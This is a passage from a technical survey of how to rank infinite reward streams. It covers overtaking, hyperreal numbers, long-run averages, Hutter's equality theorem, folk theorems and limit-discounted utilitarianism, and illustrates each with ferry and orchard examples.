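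The names vary across the literature. Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, uses "overtaking" for Gale's criterion, while *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) uses "catching-up" for von Weizsäcker's. Ord uses "overtaking" for a stricter rule, which requires the better stream's running total to stay strictly higher from some step on.

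The stricter rule matters for a stream that pays 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 otherwise. Suppose we compare it with a copy delayed by one step. The original's running total is 1 higher at exactly those steps and equal at all others. Under von Weizsäcker's and Gale's definitions, the original is better because it never falls behind and keeps moving ahead, however rarely. Ord's definition doesn't rank the two streams.

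All these versions satisfy the Pareto principle, because if one stream is never worse and sometimes better, its lead becomes positive and never falls. They satisfy time neutrality, because swapping two steps doesn't change the running totals once both steps have passed. They satisfy stationarity because a common first reward cancels out, and additivity because any stream added to both sides also cancels out. However, they are not complete, so they leave some pairs of streams unranked.

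### Brock's axioms

Adding up a long finite plan causes no trouble, so one might ask infinite plans to follow the finite ones. Brock (1970), in *An Axiomatic Basis for the Ramsey-Weizsacker Overtaking Criterion*, made this idea precise. Like Koopmans, he started from outcomes, such as consumption, and derived the rewards. For plans that have zeros after some step, he assumed three things:

- The ranking is complete.
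- It is continuous.
- It is separable, so steps at which two plans agree don't affect which is better, and at least three steps matter.

Under these conditions, the score of a finite plan is a sum with one term per step, u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + u_T(x_T). The plan must have at least three steps because separability is too weak to guarantee this form with only two.

A fourth axiom extends the ranking to infinite plans by comparing shortened versions of them, in which every reward after step n is replaced with zero. One infinite plan is better than another exactly when its shortened version is better for every n from some point on. Since the shortened plans are scored by their sums, this is the strict form of the overtaking criterion.

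Brock's axioms allow the functions u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on to differ, and even to include a discount factor. Time neutrality is a separate assumption that swapping the outcomes a and b between two steps s and t never affects the ranking. It implies that uₛ(a) + uₜ(b) equals uₛ(b) + uₜ(a) for every a and b, so uₛ and uₜ can differ only by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking either.

The fourth axiom also rules out catching-up. At every cut-off, (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) has a higher total than its delayed version, so the axiom requires it to be better overall, but catching-up makes them tie. Jonsson and Voorneveld use a weaker condition, which catching-up satisfies: if one stream is better than another at every late cut-off, it is at least as good overall. The choice between the two criteria is therefore whether to preserve the ranking that holds at every finite cut-off or to agree with the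 ordinary sum of an infinite series. This choice matters little in practice, because the criteria differ only when the lead gets arbitrarily close to zero.

The link to finite plans makes the ranking useful even to someone who expects the rewards to stop. An orchard owner who is sure the trees will last more than 100 steps, but has no idea how much longer, can choose harvesting over felling, because harvesting gives the higher total whenever the trees die after that. If the trees might die at step 50, overtaking can't settle the choice, and the owner needs probabilities for when they will die.

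### Where running totals leave a pair unranked

Suppose a ferry makes one trip a day, earning 2 on each trip out and nothing on each trip back. On the first day, the owner can start sailing or accept a payment of c to start a day later. Starting now gives (2,0,2,0,…), and waiting gives (c,2,0,2,0,…). The running total from starting now is ahead by 2 − c after an odd number of days and behind by c after an even number.

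| c | Lead of starting now, odd days | Lead, even days | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | Start now |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Unranked |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Unranked |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | Unranked |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | Wait |

For any c between 0 and 2, the lead changes sign every day for ever, so neither overtaking nor catching-up ranks the two streams. An owner who knew how many days the ferry would run should start now if the number were odd and wait if it were even. The better choice keeps alternating as the finite plan gets longer, so Brock's approach gives no answer for the infinite case.

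The unranked cases can't all be ties, because if two streams were tied, any increase in c would make waiting better. So at most one value of c can produce a tie. If we let a discount rate shrink towards zero, that value is 1.

Jonsson uses this pair of streams to show that a Markov decision process may have no best policy. In the first of his three states, one action gives a reward of 2 and leads to the second state, and the other gives a reward of c and leads to the third. The process then alternates between the second and third states whatever the agent does, giving 0 on the way to the third and 2 on the way back, so only the first choice matters. A best policy must be at least as good as every other, but when c is between 0 and 2, neither choice is at least as good as the other.

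Limiting the agent to stationary policies doesn't help, since both choices here come from stationary policies. The problem also arises in random processes. Jonsson cites work by Nowak and Vega-Amaya (1999) on examples where no stationary policy is best under this criterion.

Some economists who study long-run growth use a weaker standard, under which a policy is optimal if no other policy is better. Both of the ferry owner's choices are then optimal whenever c lies between 0 and 2. But following this standard can lead to a loss over several decisions. Suppose the owner has agreed to wait for 1.5, switches to starting now, and then switches to waiting for 0.5. Neither switch is to a worse stream, but together they leave the owner with 1 less than the original agreement. To avoid such losses, someone who uses the weaker standard needs an extra rule, for example refusing to switch unless the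 new stream is better.

Some critics also object to how the criteria rank one pair of streams. The running total of a = (1,0,1,0,…) exceeds that of b = (0,1,0,1,…) by 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so a is better under both overtaking and catching-up. Yet each stream gives a reward of 1 half the time, and many economists think they should tie. Jonsson and Voorneveld note that a tie would conflict with either the Pareto principle or stationarity. If a and b tie, stationarity lets us put a zero in front of both, so (0,a), which is b, ties with (0,b). But a is the same as (1,b), which is better than (0,b) by the Pareto principle. So a is better than b, which contradicts the tie.

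This defence covers one pair of streams, and the ferry choices remain unranked. Any explicit rule that satisfies both the Pareto principle and time neutrality must leave some pairs unranked.

### Giving streams infinite numbers

Overtaking ranks two streams but doesn't measure how good either one is. Ord gives each stream a value using infinite numbers that, unlike +∞, come in different sizes. He suggested this approach to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2004, and Marcus Pivato explored it in a 2008 working paper.

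The method treats the whole sequence of running totals as a single number. An ordinary number such as 5 corresponds to the sequence 5, 5, 5, …, and ω (omega) is the sequence 1, 2, 3, …. Addition and multiplication work position by position, so ω + 5 is 6, 7, 8, … and 2ω is 2, 4, 6, ….

The harder step is deciding when one sequence is larger than another. All but the first five terms of ω are larger than 5, so if we ignore finitely many exceptions, ω is larger than 5. By the same reasoning, it is larger than every ordinary number. But we can't use this rule to decide whether 1, 0, 1, 0, … is larger than 0, 0, 0, …, because the two sequences agree at every even position and differ at every odd one.

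To settle such cases, the construction fixes in advance which sets of positions count as large, following four rules:

- A set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large.
- For any set of positions, either that set is large or the set of all other positions is large, but not both.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The positions that two large sets have in common form a large set.

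Two sequences represent the same number if they agree on a large set of positions, and one represents a larger number than another if its terms are larger on a large set of positions. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … equals 1 if the odd positions form a large set and 0 if the even positions do.

The rules guarantee that the comparisons are consistent. If a equals b on one large set and b equals c on another, then a equals c on the overlap of those sets, which is also large. For any two sequences, the positions split into those where the first is larger, those where it is smaller and those where the two are equal. Exactly one of these three sets is large, so any two numbers can be compared.

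A choice of large sets that follows these rules is a free ultrafilter, and the numbers it produces are the hyperreal numbers. There are many free ultrafilters, but nobody can write one out in full. The proof that they exist relies on the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many choices without a rule for making them.

| Stream | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,…) | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
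| (2,2,2,…) | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| (0,1,1,…) | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |
| (1,2,3,…) | 1, 3, 6, 10, … | ω(ω+1)/2 |
| (100,0,0,…) | 100, 100, 100, 100, … | 100 |
| (1,0,1,0,…) | 1, 1, 2, 2, … | ω/2 or ω/2 + 1/2 |

The growing stream's total after T steps is T(T+1)/2. This formula holds at every position, so it also holds for ω. The alternating stream's total is T/2 after an even number of steps and T/2 + 1/2 after an odd number, so its value depends on whether the even or the odd positions form a large set. Either way, its value lies between those of the front-loaded and constant streams.

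### What the infinite numbers add

Ord accepts a comparison as settled only if it comes out the same on every free ultrafilter. The resulting ranking is the strict version of overtaking. If one stream's running total is higher from some step on, it is higher at all but finitely many steps, so that stream has the higher value on every free ultrafilter. If its total fails to be higher at infinitely many steps, those steps form a large set under some free ultrafilter, where the stream is not better.

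Choosing a single ultrafilter instead ranks every pair of streams, but in the ferry example the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of whether ω is odd or even. Starting now is better by 2 − c if the odd positions form a large set, and waiting is better by c if the even positions do. Ord suggests that averaging over ultrafilters might remove some of this arbitrariness. Giving the odd and even cases equal weight would make starting now better by 1 − c, but he has no general definition of such an average.

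Ord says that overtaking is probably simpler for anyone who only wants to rank streams, but the infinite numbers also measure how far apart streams are. For example, the stream that gives a reward of 1 at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on has a value close to log₂ω, which is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. Ord applies this to physicist Freeman Dyson's proposal that a civilisation with limited energy could last for ever by hibernating for longer and longer periods. Such a future could contain infinitely many years of experience, yet Ord puts its value at only around log ω, compared with ω for constant activity.

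Numbers such as ω also make it easy to weigh risks. A 50 per cent chance of (2,2,2,…), with nothing otherwise, is worth half of 2ω, which is ω, the same as (1,1,1,…) for certain. Comparing running totals of expected rewards gives the same answer in a case this simple, because the expected reward is 1 at every step.

A sceptic could reply that these infinite numbers only describe how fast the running totals grow. Ord largely agrees, but he compares them to irrational numbers such as π. Mathematicians could replace every statement about π with one about a sequence of fractions that approaches it, but this would be much more cumbersome. The comparison supports using the infinite numbers as a convenient notation, but not using them to rank pairs that overtaking leaves unranked.

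### Ord's list of difficulties

Ord lists six difficulties with his theory, including its dependence on ultrafilters and the lack of a principled reason to stop adding at ω rather than at some other infinite number. He suggests that the choice of stopping point may be a convention, like using a particular platinum rod to define the metre. The choice affects the streams' values more than their ranking, since a stream that is ahead of another at every step after T₀ is also ahead at every infinite stopping point.

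A related difficulty, which he calls spillover, is that a sum stopped at ω/2 would already include every finite step, so continuing to ω seems to add rewards from beyond the stream. Every infinite stopping point has this problem because there is no smallest infinite number.

The theory also can't add up rewards that are themselves infinite. The stream (1,3,5,…) has the value ω², because its running totals are 1, 4, 9 and so on. A stream worth ω at every step would seem to have the same value, ω times ω, even though each of its rewards is larger than every reward in (1,3,5,…).

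The remaining two difficulties arise in continuous time, where integrals replace sums. The method uses the running total only at whole-number times, so whatever happens in between doesn't affect the result. When a function goes to infinity at some point, Ord stops the integral 1/ω short of that point, but he has no firm justification for that distance.

Outside this list, he acknowledges that the theory is fanatical, meaning that any chance of an infinitely valuable stream, however small, outweighs every finite reward. A one-in-a-million chance of the constant stream is worth ω/1,000,000, which is more than the 100 of the front-loaded stream. Comparing running totals of expected rewards has the same consequence, although the chance of the constant stream does not pull ahead until just after step 100 million.

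### Games of infinite length

Infinite numbers can also measure the length of a game. Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, study games that have a "huge" number of rounds, more than any finite number, but still have a last round. They use Alternative Set Theory, a rival to standard set theory, rather than the hyperreal numbers.

One example is the centipede game. In each round, player 1 can stop the game, in which case neither player gets anything more. If player 1 continues and player 2 stops, player 1 loses one unit and player 2 gains three. If both continue, each gains two units and the next round begins. In the last round, player 2 gains three units by stopping and only two by continuing. Player 1 expects player 2 to stop, and so stops first to avoid losing a unit. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so if the number of rounds is finite,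 player 1 stops at once, although both players would gain if they both continued.

Now suppose the game has τ rounds, where τ is a huge number. If both players always continue, each gets 2τ. If player 2 instead stops in the last round, player 2 gets 2τ + 1. If players care only about their totals and treat all huge totals as equal, player 2 gains nothing by stopping. Continuing to the end then becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own plan. Under Sakahara and Sato's version of overtaking, players compare the difference between the two payoffs. That difference is 1, so player 2 gains by stopping in the last round, and continuing to the end is no longer an equilibrium.

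## Ranking by long-run average reward

The streams (1,0,1,0,…) and (0,1,0,1,…) each pay 1 at half of all steps, yet overtaking ranks the first above the second. If we rank streams by their long-run average instead, they tie. The mean reward over the first T steps is the running total divided by T, and the long-run average is the limit of

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T

as T grows. Mathematicians call it the Cesàro average.

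| Stream | Mean after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternating | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Front-loaded | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Growing | 5.5 | 50.5 | 500.5 | grows without limit |

Long-run average reward ranks the constant, alternating and front-loaded streams in the same order as overtaking does. Neither the growing stream nor (2,4,6,…) has a finite average, so comparing averages can't rank one above the other. A version that Jonsson uses for bounded rewards also works here. It averages one stream's lead over the other, and counts x as at least as good as y if the lower limit of x's mean lead is at least zero. The mean lead of (2,4,6,…) over the growing stream is (T+1)/2 over the first T periods, so (2,4,6,…) is better.

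### Processes that keep running

The long-run average needs no discount factor and treats all steps alike. It stays the same if we swap any two rewards, or even if we swap infinitely many pairs (steps 1 and 2, steps 3 and 4, and so on). Nakamura (2025), in *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams*, uses the name fixed-step anonymity for the stronger property that rearranging rewards within blocks of some fixed length makes no difference.

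Many rankings also put the stream with the higher average first. If one stream averages 0.1 more than another, its running total after T periods is ahead by about 0.1 × T, which grows without limit. Jonsson notes that every ranking of bounded streams agrees with the average in this way if it satisfies the Pareto principle, time neutrality, stationarity, additivity and the weak version of Brock's axiom. Someone who accepts those five conditions can therefore disagree with ranking by the average only when two streams have the same average.

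In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, every stationary policy has a finite long-run average reward. This is because the policy's expected rewards consist of a repeating pattern plus a remainder with a finite sum. The remainder doesn't affect the long-run average, which is therefore the mean of the repeating pattern. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace the use of this average, which they call the gain, to Ronald Howard's work in 1960.

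Ranking by long-run average reward suits processes that recover from early mistakes. Suppose a felled orchard yields no reward for 199 steps and then stands again. Always harvesting gives an average reward of 1 per step. Felling the trees whenever they stand gives 100 every 200 steps, an average of 1/2. Felling them once by mistake and harvesting from then on still gives an average of 1. The best policy is therefore the same whatever state the orchard is in.

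Dewanto and Gallagher classify decision processes by which states an agent can return to. In a unichain process, every stationary policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, wherever it starts. The regrowing orchard is unichain, so each such policy has the same average reward from every starting state. The original orchard is not unichain, because its trees never regrow. Always harvesting there averages 1 if the trees are standing at the start and 0 if they are already felled.

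The average works badly for a process that winds down. In the orchard with a 1 per cent storm risk and no regrowth, every policy averages 0, so always harvesting ties with leaving all the fruit on the trees.

### The axioms behind the average

The most general derivation comes from Li and Wakker (2024), in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*. They start with periodic streams, which repeat a finite block for ever. The alternating stream, for example, repeats the block (1,0). They prove that a ranking of periodic streams goes by the average exactly when it meets four conditions:

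- The ranking is complete and transitive.
- It is fair, so rearranging the rewards inside the block leaves the stream equally good.
- It is independent. If two blocks of the same length have the same reward in the same position, changing that shared reward doesn't change which stream is better.
- It is Archimedean, so enough repetitions of an advantage can make up for any disadvantage.

Independence leads to a score that adds up one term for each position in the block, and fairness requires every term to use the same function. Repeating the block (1,0) produces the same stream as repeating (1,0,1,0), so both blocks must get the same score, which therefore has to be the mean of the terms rather than their total. As in Koopmans's theorem, the proof derives the function that converts outcomes into rewards.

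Only the fairness condition excludes discounting. Li and Wakker show that the discounted sum meets all their other conditions. It fails fairness because it puts (1,0,1,0,…) above (0,1,0,1,…). Overtaking also puts the first stream above the second, so it fails fairness too. It still satisfies time neutrality, which covers only finitely many swaps.

Three more conditions extend the result to streams that don't repeat. Two exclude streams whose means grow without limit or never settle. The third allows one stream to be better than another only if two unequal periodic streams fit between them. To apply it, we repeat the first n steps of each stream forever. The same two periodic streams must fit between the resulting streams for every sufficiently large n.

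The last condition makes (100,0,0,…) and (0,0,0,…) tie. Repeating the first n steps of the front-loaded stream gives 100 every n steps. A periodic stream that gives 1 every k steps is better than this once n exceeds 100k, however large k is. So no periodic stream stays between the two streams, and they must tie. Li and Wakker attribute the neglect of finitely many generations mainly to fairness, but the exact tie also depends on this last condition. They show that without it, a ranking can meet all the other conditions and still put one stream above others with the same average.

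*An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance* (Marinacci, 1998) assumes more directly that (100,0,0,…) and (0,0,0,…) are equally good. Under its time invariance axiom, deleting any finite number of steps from the start of a stream doesn't change how good it is, and deleting the 100 from the first stream gives the second.

Marinacci also needs an axiom of patience, under which rearranging a stream's steps makes no difference as long as it preserves how often rewards of each size occur. Without that restriction, a stream that has a reward of 1 at every second step and 0 otherwise would tie with one that has a reward of 1 at every fourth, because both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s. Together with more technical conditions, his axioms imply that streams are ranked by their averages wherever those exist.

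Marinacci defends time invariance by arguing that any ranking meant as the limit of discounting must satisfy it. This is true if one multiplies the discounted sum by 1−γ, as he does, because the front-loaded stream is then worth 100(1−γ), which shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Without that multiplier, the stream's value stays at 100. His argument therefore supports time invariance only for someone who already wants to measure reward per step.

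Other derivations replace some of these conditions. According to Li and Wakker, Marcus Pivato was the first to derive the average for truly infinite sequences. His *A Characterization of Cesàro Average Utility* (2020) requires a continuous utility function and ranks streams in which outcomes have limiting frequencies. Nakamura replaces separability with two weak forms of additivity. The ranking of two streams must stay the same when the same amount is added to a single step of both, and the ranking of two periodic streams must stay the same when a periodic stream is added to both. He also weakens the Pareto principle, requiring a stream to rank higher only if it is better at every step by at least some fixed amount.

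In *Planning for the long run*, Khan and Stinchcombe (2018) derive welfare functions that treat present and future people equally and satisfy the Pareto principle except on null sets (groups of generations with no weight). They distinguish problems in which the influence of early events fades from those in which the future depends on early decisions. In the second kind, how much risk to take depends on the curvature of the welfare function. Jonsson lists their work among the derivations of the long-run average, while Li and Wakker group it with rankings that ordinary numbers can't represent.

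### What the average leaves out

Changing finitely many rewards never changes the long-run average, so ranking streams by their average violates the Pareto principle. In each row of this table, the first stream is never worse and sometimes better, but the two averages are equal.

| Better stream under Pareto | Worse stream | Lead after T steps | Both averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100,0,0,…) | (0,0,0,…) | 100 | 0 |
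| (1,1,1,…) | (0,1,1,…) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 3/2, 4/3, 5/4, …) | (1,1,1,…) | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T | 1 |
| 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16, …, otherwise 0 | (0,0,0,…) | about √T | 0 |

The problem affects decisions too. In the ferry example, starting now and waiting a day both average 1 however much the owner is paid to wait, so ranking by the average permits the owner to turn down a million. Jonsson calls this neglect of finite improvements the standard criticism of the average.

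One defence of ranking by long-run average is that a finite gain is negligible over an endless future. A single payment of 100 adds 0.1 per step over 1,000 steps, but only 0.0001 over a million. This is a good reason to prefer a permanent gain of 0.01 per step over the single payment, since the permanent gain is worth more in total after 10,000 steps. But if two streams differ only in the payment of 100, no larger gain outweighs it, so the defence gives little reason to turn it down.

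The defence also covers only finite gains, while the average can fail to reflect infinite ones. The stream that gives a reward of 1 at steps 1, 4, 9 and so on has accumulated 1,000 after a million steps, and its total grows without limit, yet it ties with a stream of zeros. In the third row, the first stream is better at every step and still doesn't rank higher. Li and Wakker point out that this last failure disappears if different rewards always differ by at least some fixed amount, because being better at every step then raises the average. The stream with rewards at square-numbered steps would still tie with zeros.

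The long-run average also can't distinguish between plans that end. Their rewards are zero after some step, so they all average 0, although their totals may be very different.

An agent that ignores each finite loss can also lose all its reward. Skipping one more harvest never lowers an orchard owner's long-run average, so the owner may skip every harvest, which lowers the average from 1 to 0.

The defence therefore supports comparing averages first, but not treating equal averages as ties. Jonsson describes the average as unselective and overtaking as overselective. Some other criteria keep the average's strict rankings and break many of its ties.

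### When the average does not exist

A stream of bounded rewards may have no long-run average. An example is a stream that gives 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for four, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before.

| After the run of | Steps so far | Total reward | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| two 0s | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| four 1s | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| eight 0s | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
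| sixteen 1s | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| thirty-two 0s | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |

Each run is longer than all the earlier runs combined, so the mean keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 and has no limit. If the runs grow by one step at a time instead (1, 00, 111, 0000, …), each run is a shrinking share of the steps so far, and Hutter shows that the mean converges to 1/2.

Longer runs make the mean swing more widely. Marinacci proves that if the runs have lengths N, N², N³ and so on, the mean has a lower limit of 1/(N+1) and an upper limit of N/(N+1). For runs of 9, 81, 729 and so on, these limits are 0.1 and 0.9.

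A stream with unbounded rewards can still have a long-run average. If the only rewards are 1 at step 1, 2 at step 4, 3 at step 9 and so on, the total by step n² is n(n+1)/2, so the long-run average is 1/2.

The usual remedy is to score each stream by the lower limit of its means, which gives the doubling stream 1/3. This ranks every pair of bounded streams, but the score is not additive, and adding the same stream to both members of a pair can reverse their order. Let x be the doubling stream, and let y be the stream that is 1 whenever x is 0 and 0 whenever x is 1. The mean of y also swings between 1/3 and 2/3, so y scores 1/3 too. A constant stream of 0.4 ranks above x. Adding y to both turns x into a constant stream of 1s, which scores 1, and turns the other stream into 0.4 + y, which scores 0.4 + 1/3, or about 0.73.

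Marinacci builds in this preference for steadiness by assuming that a mixture of two equally good streams is at least as good as either. Half of x plus half of y gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and scores 1/2, more than either stream alone. In his model, the agent has many ways of weighting the steps and scores each stream by the weighting that gives it the lowest value.

Marinacci's axioms lead to what he calls the Polya Index, rather than to the lower limit of the means. The index averages only a late portion of the stream, such as the last 1 per cent of the first T steps. It takes the lower limit of that average as T grows, and then makes the portion smaller and smaller. The two scores agree when the long-run average exists but can be far apart when it doesn't. For the doubling stream, the last 1 per cent of the steps often falls entirely within a run of 0s, so the Polya Index is 0.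 He could not find a further axiom that would select the lower limit of the means instead.

Jonsson applies the lower limit to the mean lead, which preserves additivity but leaves some pairs unranked. For example, the mean lead of x over y swings between −1/3 and 1/3, so neither counts as at least as good as the other. The doubling stream is better than a constant 0.3 and worse than a constant 0.7, but this method can't compare it with a constant 0.5. Nakamura looks for complete rankings that agree with the average wherever it exists and remain additive for all bounded streams. His conditions set upper and lower bounds on each stream's score but don't always determine it exactly.

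A stationary policy in a finite decision process can't produce the doubling stream, because its expected rewards settle into a repeating pattern. The problem can arise when a policy depends on the date or on a growing memory of the past, as when a ferry owner alternates between working and resting for periods that keep doubling.

### Hutter's equality theorem

Hutter proves that if the discounted value at step k has a limit as k grows, and the average reward from the first step on also has a limit, the two limits are equal. The discounted value is a weighted mean of the rewards from step k on, using his date-based weights, which never increase and have a finite sum. The result holds for any bounded rewards and any weights of this kind.

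When rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and the weights are geometric with γ = 0.9, the discounted value is 0.526 at every step with reward 1 and 0.474 at every step with reward 0, so it has no limit, although the average reward is 1/2. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the discounted value approaches 1/2.

Whether one limit guarantees the other depends on how fast the agent's horizon grows. Hutter measures the horizon by dividing the total remaining weight by the weight of the current step. This quasi-horizon is closely related to the effective horizon.

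| Weight of step k | Quasi-horizon at step k | If the average exists, must the discounted limit exist? | If the discounted limit exists, must the average exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| γᵏ | 1/(1−γ) | No | Yes |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | k + 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1/(k ln² k) | about k ln k | Yes | No |

The average settles only if each run of high or low rewards becomes a tiny share of the steps so far. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to k, it then covers more and more runs, so the discounted value settles too. Conversely, the discounted value settles only if each run becomes short compared with the horizon. If the horizon grows no faster than in proportion to k, each run then also becomes a tiny share of the steps so far, so the average settles too.

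The runs of ones and zeros illustrate both failures. When the runs grow by one step at a time, the long-run average is 1/2, but a geometric agent's horizon eventually fits inside a single run, so its discounted value is close to 1 at the start of a long run of ones and close to 0 at the start of a long run of zeros. When the runs double in length, an agent with weights 1/(k ln² k) looks ahead over more and more runs as time passes, and its discounted value approaches 1/2 although the long-run average doesn't exist. With weights 1/(k(k+1)), the discounted value swings between 1/3 and 2/3, as the running average does.

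For geometric weights, the theorem applies to few streams, because the discounted value converges only if the rewards do. The discounted value at step k is (1−γ) times the current reward plus γ times the value at step k+1, so if the values approach a limit, the rewards must approach the same limit.

The weights must also never increase. If every odd step has zero weight, the alternating stream has a discounted value of 0 but an average of 1/2.

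Despite the theorem, averaging and discounting can still favor different plans today. The front-loaded stream has an average of 0, and its discounted value is also 0 from step 2 on. At step 1, however, its discounted value still includes the reward of 100. The two methods agree in Hutter's limit because the starting point keeps moving forward, which eventually excludes every early reward.

### Very patient players in repeated games

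Game theorists use the average to model players who care about the long run and hardly at all about any single round. Marinacci cites a classical theorem that, for bounded rewards, the discounted sum multiplied by 1−γ has a limit as γ approaches 1 exactly when the average exists, and that the limit then equals the average.

Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose the game never ends, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Defecting gives at most (3,1,1,…) from then on, which averages 1, while continued cooperation averages 2. Neither player can gain by defecting, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Players who discount need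 γ to be at least 1/2 for the same result, because the extra 1 from the first defection raises a discounted sum but not a long-run average.

The same threat can support many other agreements. Suppose the first player defects alone in every third round and both cooperate in the rest. Their average payoffs are then 7/3 and 4/3. The second player still prefers this to the average of 1 that would follow a breach. Folk theorems generalise this reasoning to show that, roughly, players can sustain any average payoffs they can jointly produce, as long as each gets at least the average the others could hold them down to. Marinacci credits Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and also Ariel Rubinstein, with the classic versions for completely patient players.

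Because finite gains don't change the long-run average, some surprising agreements are stable under it. Suppose each player forgives the other's first 1,000 defections and starts to punish only after that. A player could defect 1,000 times, gain 1,000 in total and then cooperate forever. The player's average would still be 2, so under the average the player has no reason to defect, and full cooperation remains an equilibrium. Under overtaking, the extra 1,000 makes defecting better, so full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

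Players can condition their moves on the whole history of the game, so they can produce payoffs whose long-run average doesn't exist. Theorists therefore often use the lower limit of the means, although its axiomatic basis is unclear. According to Marinacci, a companion paper of his proves the folk theorems for completely patient players from conditions on preferences alone, so the results don't depend on a particular formula, such as the lower limit or the Polya Index.

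## Letting the discount rate shrink towards zero

Discounting counts every reward, but it needs a choice of γ, and any γ below 1 favours earlier steps. The long-run average favours no step, but it ignores every finite gain. Jonsson and Voorneveld propose a criterion that avoids both problems, which they call limit-discounted utilitarianism. To apply it, we discount the difference between two streams and see what happens as γ rises towards 1. Stream x is at least as good as stream y if the lower limit of

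(x₁ − y₁) + γ(x₂ − y₂) + γ²(x₃ − y₃) + …

as γ approaches 1 is at least zero. If the reverse is not also true, x is better. The table gives this sum, the discounted lead of x over y, for several pairs.

| x | y | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | Constant | 90 | 9,900 | 999,000 | +∞ |
| Constant | Front-loaded | −90 | 0 | 900 | +∞ |
| Alternating | Front-loaded | −94.7 | −49.7 | 400.3 | +∞ |
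| Constant | (0,1,1,…) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,1,0,…) | (0,1,0,1,…) | 0.526 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 1/2 |
| (100,0,0,…) | (0,100,0,…) | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The criterion ranks the four test streams in the same order as overtaking does. The last row shows why it is time neutral. Moving the 100 one step later lowers the discounted sum by 100(1−γ), which is positive for every γ below 1 but shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so the two streams tie.

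A reader of *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, an essay that champions the criterion, objected that a discounting agent ignores everything beyond its effective horizon. This property is called dictatorship of the present, and *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* attributes it to ordinary discounting whenever rewards are bounded. The objection holds for any fixed γ, but not in the limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 now is worth more than an endless stream of 1s that starts after 459 empty steps. At γ = 0.999, that stream is worth about 632, and its value grows without bound as γ approaches 1. The same happens after any number of empty steps, so the endless stream is always worth more in the limit.

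### What a delay costs

Compare u = (1,0,1,0,…) with the same stream one step later and a reward of c in front, (c,1,0,1,0,…). The difference is (1−c, −1, 1, −1, …), and its discounted sum is

1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … − c = 1/(1+γ) − c.

This tends to 1/2 − c, so the original stream is better if c is below 1/2, the delayed one if c is above 1/2, and they tie if c equals 1/2. A fixed γ can give a different answer. With c = 0.51, an agent with γ = 0.9 prefers the original by about 0.016, but any agent with γ above about 0.961 prefers the delayed version.

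The break-even payment of 1/2 equals the stream's long-run average for a general reason. Delaying a stream with discounted sum V by one step reduces the sum to γV, a loss of (1−γ)V. If rewards are bounded and the long-run average exists, this loss tends to that average as γ tends to 1. In the limit, a one-step delay therefore reduces the sum by 1 for the constant stream, 1/2 for the alternating stream and 0 for the front-loaded stream.

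Jonsson and Voorneveld turn this into an axiom, the compensation principle. If a stream u has a long-run average ū, then (ū,u) is exactly as good as u.

For a constant stream, the Pareto principle already implies that only the constant reward itself can make up for one step of delay. For a stream that repeats two rewards, (a,b,a,b,…), suppose that receiving some reward c first makes up for one step of delay. By stationarity, a second c makes up for a second step, so (c,c,a,b,a,b,…) ties with (a,b,a,b,…). These two streams differ only at the first two steps, where their totals are 2c and a + b. The Pareto principle, time neutrality and additivity together rank such pairs by their totals, so c must be (a+b)/2.

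With the weak version of Brock's axiom, the argument extends to streams whose average over any long enough stretch is close to the overall average. The argument does not cover the stream (0,1,0,0,1,1,0,0,0,1,1,1,…), which averages 1/2 but contains stretches of zeros of every length. Setting the payment for this stream at 1/2 is a further assumption.

The argument also relies on the compensation principle, according to which some reward c exactly compensates for delaying u by one period, so that u and (c,u) tie. Overtaking satisfies the argument's other axioms but leaves u and (c,u) unranked for every c strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks these streams are incomparable can therefore reject the principle without giving up any of the other axioms.

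The principle gives a moderate answer to the dispute about (1,0,1,0,…) and (0,1,0,1,…). The first stream ties with (1/2,1,0,1,0,…), which is better than (0,1,0,1,…) by the Pareto principle. So the first stream is better, as the Pareto principle and stationarity require, but only by half a unit.

### The characterisation theorem

Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that limit discounting satisfies the Pareto principle, additivity and the compensation principle. They also prove that any ranking with these three properties must agree with limit discounting on every pair of bounded streams whose difference either has a finite sum or repeats from some step on.

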